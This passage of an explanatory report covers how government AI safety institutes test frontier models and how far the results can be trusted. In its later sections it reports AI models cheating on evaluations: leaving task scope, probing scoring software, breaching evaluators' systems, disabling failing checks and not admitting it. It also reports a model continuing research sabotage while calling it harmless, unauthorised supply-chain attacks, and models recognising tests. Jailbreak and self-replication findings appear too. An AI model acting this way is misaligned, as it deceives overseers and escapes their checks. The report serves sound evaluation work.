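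Counting only full completions also leaves out how far a model got. Across all ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 but never finished, so a count of full completions would have given it zero, the same as models that barely got started.

Testers then read transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, because scores alone can mislead. They look for failures not caused by a lack of ability, such as a misunderstood instruction or a refusal, and for false successes, such as cheating, which AISI has found in all its evaluations of hacking ability. For example, Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the test provided little evidence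 about its skill with industrial equipment.

Transcripts of long tasks can be too long for anyone to read in full. AISI has released two tools to help, Inspect Scout and Transect, and testers can use other models to search for suspicious passages. Checking a sample of those searches by hand is still some of the most important work in the evaluation.

### What "30 per cent" means

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. For example, a briefing might tell a minister that Mythos Preview has a 30 per cent chance of taking over a company's network because it succeeded in three of ten attempts. That result would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 15 or 50 per cent. At 15 per cent, the model would succeed three or more times in ten about 18 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, it would succeed three times or fewer about 17 per cent of the time.

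Statisticians express this as a confidence interval. A standard choice for small samples is the Wilson interval, which for a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. If testers followed this procedure many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate. AISI published the count of three in ten but attached no interval to it.

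How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the minister has to decide. A warning to companies with weak defences, for example, makes sense at either end of the interval, because an attacker whose failures go unnoticed can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 97 per cent at a true success rate of 30 per cent, and still about 69 per cent at a rate of 11 per cent.

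Suppose the minister wants to know whether a new version is more dangerous than the last. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same range, where it succeeded in six of ten attempts. That is double the earlier observed rate, but its interval is about 31 to 83 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one. If both versions had a true rate of 45 per cent, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement came from Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in three of ten attempts.

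More attempts would narrow the interval, but they are expensive. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would run from 22 to 40 per cent, but the attempts would use up to 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion. AISI has released a tool called optstop that is meant to make this spending more efficient by continuing tests whose results are still uncertain and stopping those whose results have settled.

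### One network or all networks?

The interval from 11 to 60 per cent is also limited because it describes Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones, while the minister cares about company networks in general. Extra attempts would not remove this limit.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the test questions might happen to be easy or hard. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence is too weak to say that one would do better on similar questions elsewhere.

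To estimate both, NIST proposes a generalised linear mixed model, which is well established in other fields but which AI testers rarely use. In its simplest form, the model gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty. The logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals the ability minus the difficulty. A system whose ability exceeds a question's difficulty by one has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability falls short by one has a 27 per cent chance. Fitting the model to all the results together helps testers tell whether a high score comes from a strong system or from easy questions.

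NIST tried the method on results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but had narrower intervals. It also showed where the uncertainty came from. Some of the models averaged about 83 per cent on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and the other about spotting invalid arguments. They tended to give consistent results each time they saw the same question about tables, but did much better on some of these questions than others. Their results on a single question about arguments varied more from one try to the next. A tester can therefore get a more precise result by adding new questions to the first task and repeating the existing ones in the second.

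The method that gives the narrower intervals makes more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check. NIST also found a reason to be careful with human baselines. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

Mythos Preview finished one of two cyber ranges in three of ten attempts and at first could not finish the other. Two ranges are too few for any statistical method to show much about how often the model would succeed against company networks in general. To estimate that, AISI would need many more ranges, built to resemble the variety of networks that companies run.

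### Writing the report

In January 2026 NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, a common type of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft is voluntary, draws on CAISI's work with American AI companies and is mainly for the technical staff who run tests. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and analyze the results.

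*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST asks testers to record what ability they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or is a stand-in. NIST considers it especially important to decide whether a model has internet access, because the model may find the answers online. It also asks testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST warns that automated benchmarks work less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people than for structured tasks with checkable answers.

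Researchers at Princeton argued in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that evaluations should measure the reliability of AI agents as well as their accuracy. An agent that succeeds on the same seven tasks every time has the same average score as one that succeeds on a different seven each time, but anyone planning to depend on an agent would want to know which kind it is.

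AISI's report on Mythos Preview follows much of this advice. It gives the number of attempts and the budget, and it limits its main conclusion to small, weakly defended company systems, which the model is "at least capable" of attacking on its own once it has access to the network. AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" about well-defended systems.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* omitted that caution, reporting that AISI had found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested the model on a hardened network and had said it didn't know whether the model could do this. An institute can't prevent all such errors, but it could make them less likely by stating, next to the headline result, what it did not test.

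### People with and without the model

Mythos Preview attacked the range by itself. With biological and chemical weapons, governments often worry more about what a person could do with a model's help, which the model's exam results don't reliably predict. A model might answer every question correctly and still be useless to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. It might also make mistakes that an expert would easily spot and correct.

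A human uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. It is usually a randomised controlled trial, like those used for medicines. Suppose an institute recruits 40 volunteers with little training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. It randomly assigns 20 of them to use only internet search and the other 20 to use both internet search and the model Heron. If six people in the first group and ten in the second finish the task, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

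With groups this small, however, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 45, so the institute could not rule out that Heron didn't help or that it helped a lot. Larger groups would narrow the interval, but suitable volunteers are hard to find and each may need days of supervision.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological problems of such trials and possible solutions. One obvious problem is that people in the comparison group may secretly use another AI model at home, which would make Heron look less helpful than it is. Another is that volunteers who have never used Heron may get little out of it in the first week and much more after a month. The "status quo" for the comparison also keeps changing. If everyone already has a good free model, a trial that compares Heron with internet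 search alone doesn't measure the extra risk of releasing Heron.

The US government has only begun to standardise this work. NIST's November draft on uplift is still open for comment, so its recommendations may change. Timing also limits what uplift studies can contribute to release decisions. An institute with a few days' access to a model can run hundreds of automated tests, but it can't recruit volunteers and watch them work in a laboratory. It can instead run the trial on an earlier model and estimate how much the new one adds, or finish the trial after the new model is released.

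## What have the institutes found?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is the fullest public record of an institute's results. It combines two years of tests on more than 30 models and tracks the best result any model had achieved by a given date. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. Progress was fast in every field. Readers can't use the results to compare companies because AISI left out the models' names. It also withheld details of its most dangerous tasks, so outsiders can't repeat them.

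### Hacking

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 per cent of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later, the best models completed about half, and one had become the first to complete an expert-level task. AISI also measures progress by how long a task would take a human expert. In early 2023, the best models had an even chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert more than an hour. AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months.

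AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, puts the doubling time at 4.7 months instead. At the old rate, task length grows almost threefold in a year, and at the new one almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. The choice of starting point may explain part of the change, because AISI fitted the new figure to models since late 2024, while its December chart goes back to early 2023.

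To get these numbers, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resulting 80 per cent time horizon was 16 minutes. The trend doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

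The bigger problem is that the test is becoming too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even on the small computing budget that AISI uses to keep results comparable. AISI therefore cannot measure how far such models' abilities exceed what its longest tasks require. It is now building harder cyber ranges, some with active defences.

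Outside researchers have found a similar pace. AISI used results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, to calculate that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and found a doubling time for hacking of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. The agreement is reassuring, but all three estimates use METR's method, so they could be wrong in the same way if the time an expert needs is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI.

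### Chemistry and biology

AISI asked models more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, on topics such as planning experiments and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored about 60 per cent higher than the experts in biology, or roughly 61 per cent. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, they beat the experts by almost 90 per cent.

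AISI also ran uplift studies. In one, people without a scientific background tried to write a step-by-step laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent of the other group would have.

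Even a feasible plan may fail when a beginner tries to carry it out. AISI reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second result doesn't prove that heavier use helped, because people who try harder may both consult the model more and do better anyway. The models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often failed to put them together in the right order.

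In October 2026 AISI published results on removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins, as a possible defence. AISI found that this blocked harmful abilities with little damage to useful ones, but that further training might bring the harmful ones back.

### Autonomy and safeguards

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40 per cent. AISI also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting computers. On 11 of these tasks, the top success rate rose from under 5 per cent for models from early 2023 to more than 60 per cent in summer 2025. Models were better at getting money and computers than at installing themselves on a computer and staying on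 it. The tasks were simplified versions of what a model would have to do in practice.

These results don't show that models would copy themselves unprompted, and AISI had found no model that did. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and found no model reasoning about doing so. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. The search might also have missed a model that hid its intentions well.

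In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without being prompted to, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack targets software or services that the real target depends on. This behaviour differs from self-copying and sandbagging, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 findings, but it does mean that the absence of those two behaviours was limited reassurance.

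When AISI tested safeguards, it found universal jailbreaks for every system. The answers it extracted were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. An expert needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. Companies had put much less work into preventing other kinds of misuse, and jailbreaks for these were often far easier to find.

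AISI found almost no tendency for more capable models to be harder to jailbreak. Differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI's automated jailbreaking technique of February 2026 also makes hours of expert effort a less useful measure of robustness, because an attacker who can automate the search needs less of an expert's time.

### Influence on people

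AISI measured people's political attitudes before and after they talked to a model. Larger models shifted attitudes more, but training a model to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. Techniques that made models more persuasive, such as making many checkable claims, also tended to make them less accurate.

Ordinary chatbot use may not mislead voters. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users, equivalent to about 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an AISI experiment, chatbots and internet search improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. This is consistent with the danger coming mainly from someone setting up a model to persuade, rather than from people asking it questions.

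AISI also found that a third of 2,028 people in a representative British sample had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. During one outage of a companion service, posts in an online community of its users rose to more than 30 times the normal rate, and many described feelings like withdrawal, though people who post there are probably more attached than most users. In April 2026 AISI reported that how much a model panders to users depends on how they phrase their messages.

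### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so governments want to know how long it takes for an ability found only in closed models to reach models anyone can download. In December 2025, AISI estimated this gap at 4 to 8 months in general, using other organisations' data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses AISI's own hacking tests and gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

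AISI measures the gap by finding a closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it does poorly on long tasks in general.

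The lag of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model better than it describes open-weight models in general. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best hacking model even when it was new. However, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro at advertised prices, compared with $85 with either Opus model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

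AISI warned that its July figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump made by Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it was good at building complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview was, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making competitors' open-weight models look dangerous, but CAISI had independently called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Defenders seem to have had about four months to prepare between Mythos Preview and an open-weight model with this skill.

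### CAISI and the Chinese models

Most of the results that CAISI has published under that name concern Chinese models. Three of its evaluations compared them with American models across several fields:

| Chinese models | Published | What CAISI tested | American models compared | Main result on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, including ability, cost, security and censorship | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best DeepSeek model behind on almost every benchmark |
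| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, and cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine benchmarks in four fields, security and safeguards | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, from six months earlier; four months behind in hacking |

The 2025 evaluation was the harshest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation was "clear that American AI dominates".

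The findings depend heavily on which models are compared, as the results on cost show. The 2025 finding was that one American model was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. For V4 Pro, CAISI tried to make the comparison fair by excluding American models that were much weaker or charged much more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. But excluding expensive models removes those that would make DeepSeek look cheapest. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 and found that V4 Pro matched it on short hacking tasks and cost 28 cents per task, while Opus cost $12.50. Both results can be right, but they give very different impressions of V4 Pro's price.

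The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found a lag of eight months because it included tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, but it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. In hacking the scores were 32 and 71 per cent, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which helps protect against picking ones that favour American models. No developer can have trained on the private test, but nobody outside CAISI can check whether it is fair.

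Safeguards also complicate comparisons between downloadable and closed models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the ability scores for the closed models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 come from versions with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. This is the right way to find out which country's developers are ahead, but the public can't use those versions, while anyone can download GLM-5.2 and strip out its safeguards. For an ordinary criminal, the gap in useful ability is therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

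CAISI also found strengths in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked an agent built on the model, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. However, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an obviously criminal purpose. Because CAISI reported strengths as well as weaknesses, its evaluation is more believable than Lutnick's summary of the 2025 evaluation.

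### Can one institute reproduce another's results?

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They published results on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on OpenAI's o1 in December, having tested both models before release. In July 2025 AISI reported on a wider international exercise in testing agents, which covered fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information and was meant mainly to improve testing methods. Joint testing lets institutes share skills and costs, but it produces only one result, and someone else has to reproduce that result independently to show whether it is reliable.

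The same is true of the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before anyone could download the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

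The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, up to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and never reached the last stage. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the estimates for other models because it is based on this benchmark alone.

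Separate tests of GLM-5.2 give some real evidence of agreement. AISI and CAISI each concluded, with different sets of tasks, that it was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. ExploitBench offers a closer check, because Japan's AI Safety Institute ran it too. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes how the Japanese institute first got a score for GLM-5.3 that was far too low, then changed its settings and tried again. As percentages of the maximum score, the results were:

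| Model | CAISI | Japan, original settings | Japan, revised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | About 61 (best of three attempts) | 3.8 | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 32.6 | Not rerun |

With the original settings, GLM-5.3 looked much worse than the model it replaced. The Japanese testers read the records and found that the model had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, which mostly controlled whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and its score rose from 3.8 to 52.1 per cent. Because they changed all three at once, they couldn't tell which change had raised the score.

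After the correction, the two institutes ranked the three models in the same order and gave GLM-5.2 almost identical scores. That is encouraging, but the Japanese testers had a reason to look for a mistake, because others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. If the first score had been 30 per cent instead of 3.8, they might well have published it. An institute that is first to test a model has no earlier reports to alert it to an error.

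The International Network is trying to make such differences less common. Its members, from nine countries and the European Union, met in San Diego in December 2025 to compare practices for automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the resulting list of agreed practices and open questions in February and described the consensus as preliminary. The members continued the work in Seoul, and AISI published an update on best practice and open questions in July. This work concerns how to test models, which is easier to agree on than what a particular model can do.

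The institutes' methods still differ in ways that affect their results. On ExploitBench, the Japanese institute gave each model one try at each task, while CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three and kept the best, which can only raise the score. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short hacking tasks, CAISI allowed V4 Pro a million "weighted" tokens on a similar test, and the Japanese institute instead limited the number of exchanges to 300. The institutes also calculate a model's lag differently. AISI looks for an older model with matching hacking results, while CAISI combines several fields into one ability score, weighting each field equally. Estimates that V4 Pro is five months behind and eight months behind can therefore both be correct.

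### What only a government could have found

Outside researchers could have produced many of these findings. Universities run surveys of voters and experiments on persuasion, and anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. Work by METR and Lyptus also shows the growth in the length of hacking tasks.

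Closed models with reduced safeguards are harder for outsiders to test. A private evaluator can sometimes get permission, but a government institute can more easily get it from several competitors at once. Anthropic can test its own models without safeguards, but OpenAI has little reason to give Anthropic an unprotected GPT-5.5. CAISI tested both companies' models in the same setup with their outer safeguards off, so officials could compare them without relying on either company's figures.

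Published results that needed secret knowledge are much harder to find. AISI's published biology results mostly compare models with scientists or measure how much models help beginners, and a well-funded university could do both. Classified information about weapons would matter most for the high-risk tasks, whose details AISI withheld to prevent misuse. If secret knowledge has given the institutes an advantage there, the evidence is in material available to officials but not to the public.

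## How far can evaluation results be trusted?

An institute can run a test carefully, report its sample size and still publish a misleading result. The model may have cheated, or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Readers may also take a test that found no sign of a danger as proof that the danger is absent, or apply the result to an untested product.

### When models cheat

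AISI's cyber tests ask a model to hack within set limits. By AISI's definition, a model cheats when it leaves the scope of the task or breaks a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to cheat without being told to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Mythos Preview. If AISI ran the other models about as often as GPT-5.4, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and thinks that how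 a company trains its model matters more.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target and probed the scoring software for answers. In one test, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

To find the cheating, AISI had another AI model read the record of each run and flag suspicious actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. It may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. If the monitor caught four cheating runs in five, GPT-5.4 would have cheated in about 84 runs instead of 67. The real miss rate is hard to estimate because the check would leave out the kinds of cheating that people tend to overlook.

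When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of cheating cases, because it decides how much to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40 per cent of cases. In one run, its reasoning considered whether a step would break the rules, and the model then took a different forbidden step.

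These rates count attempts, including those that failed, so they don't mean that a seventh of GPT-5.4's score is false. AISI also has people review transcripts for the capability results it publishes, and to its knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results. Such review is more reliable when the transcript shows a model downloading the answer than when an unintended shortcut looks like skilful hacking. AISI also worries that faster release schedules will leave outside testers too little time for review.

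The American institute, CAISI, defines cheating more broadly. When it searched its old test records in late 2025, it counted any solution that the evaluator had not intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular software flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scoring program accepted this. On a test of 498 software repairs, o4-mini passed five without properly fixing the problem, in one case by disabling the check that kept failing, which added only about one percentage point to its score in total. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests and that failed attempts were much more common.

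CAISI has since removed internet access from its coding tests and, in its cyber tests, limited it to installing software and visiting approved websites. It also rewrote unclear rules. These changes make cheating harder but the tests less realistic, since programmers and criminals can use the internet.

METR had a much worse problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the time horizon at which a model succeeds half the time. To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form, the curve is

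$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The longest tasks have a large influence on $h$, and if a model passes nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50 per cent somewhere beyond the tasks that METR has. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate therefore depended on what it did with those runs:

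| Runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not think any of the three ways of handling cheating gives a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task legitimately. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

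METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Because of the cheating, an outside evaluator relied more on the company's own evidence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

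### When models recognise a test

Cheating usually leaves some trace in a transcript, but a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may leave none.

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included two AISI researchers, measured it by showing 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which were which. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

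These figures probably overstate what models notice during an ordinary test, since Li and colleagues told them to look for signs of testing. The measurement is also sensitive to which model wrote the real transcripts, which accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

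*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, gives some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. But the episodes that made a model suspicious may also have had the most obvious hazards, which would produce the same gap. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then poured a liquid because it decided that the test called for it.

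In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, AISI tested four Anthropic models as research assistants in 297 simulated scenarios. None sabotaged the research on its own initiative. In a second test, AISI gave the models a history in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time and often presented the work as harmless, whereas Opus 4.7 never continued it. All four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked, so AISI says it can't rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

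How much this undermines the result depends on which clues reveal the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate clues in the environment, such as implausible files, from clues in the task. They copied the tools of a real coding assistant and gave models ordinary programming tasks. When shown one test transcript and one real transcript, the best model identified the test only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were much better at identifying tests in the sabotage scenarios, often because the work seemed unusually sensitive.

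Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task is less of a problem, because a model given the same sensitive task at a real company may be just as suspicious, in which case its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This seems right but incomplete. A real company also has years of messages and a working codebase that a simulation can't easily fake, and a model might become convinced that the situation was real only after seeing those.

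Even the test environment is hard to disguise. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a closed-off test system and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still found AISI's name, made an inference about who one of its operators was, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place.

Evaluators can also vary the test to see what changes the behaviour. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, also from April 2026, covers more than 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 simulated environments. AISI switched 12 features on and off and counted how often the models did things that people would disapprove of. Half of the features, such as a conflict between the AI's goals and its operators' goals, were strategic, meaning they would matter to an AI pursuing its own goals. The others included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions to behave.

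The strategic features explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour. Giving a model explicit goals, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, made bad behaviour about 1.5 times as common. That counts against the view that such incidents result only from confusion. But plain instructions mattered about as much, and AISI acknowledges that choosing different features might have changed the split. It also can't say why a conflict of goals has this effect. A model might be pursuing its own aims, or the conflict might just draw its attention to the opportunity to misbehave.

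Evaluators can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, though models can do more and more without writing anything down. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. AISI's estimate, based only on mathematics tasks, is 30 minutes. A model would need far less reasoning than that to decide that it is probably being tested.

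Researchers with access to a model's internals can study it without asking it anything. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers found the internal signals linked to recognising a test, altered them, and saw safety-related behaviour change. An institute could use this method to check whether a model behaves worse when those signals are suppressed. But for most closed models, the institutes can only send prompts.

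METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse misbehaviour. METR says it might be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Officials can't use a test to distinguish a trustworthy model from a careful deceiver if both would score well on it.

### What a clean result can rule out

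Even if models never cheated or recognised a test, a clean result would have limits. Suppose an institute runs the imaginary model Heron 475 times, as often as AISI ran GPT-5.4, and sees no dangerous act. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{475}$. Setting it to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible by the usual standard:

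$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/475} \approx 0.0063$$

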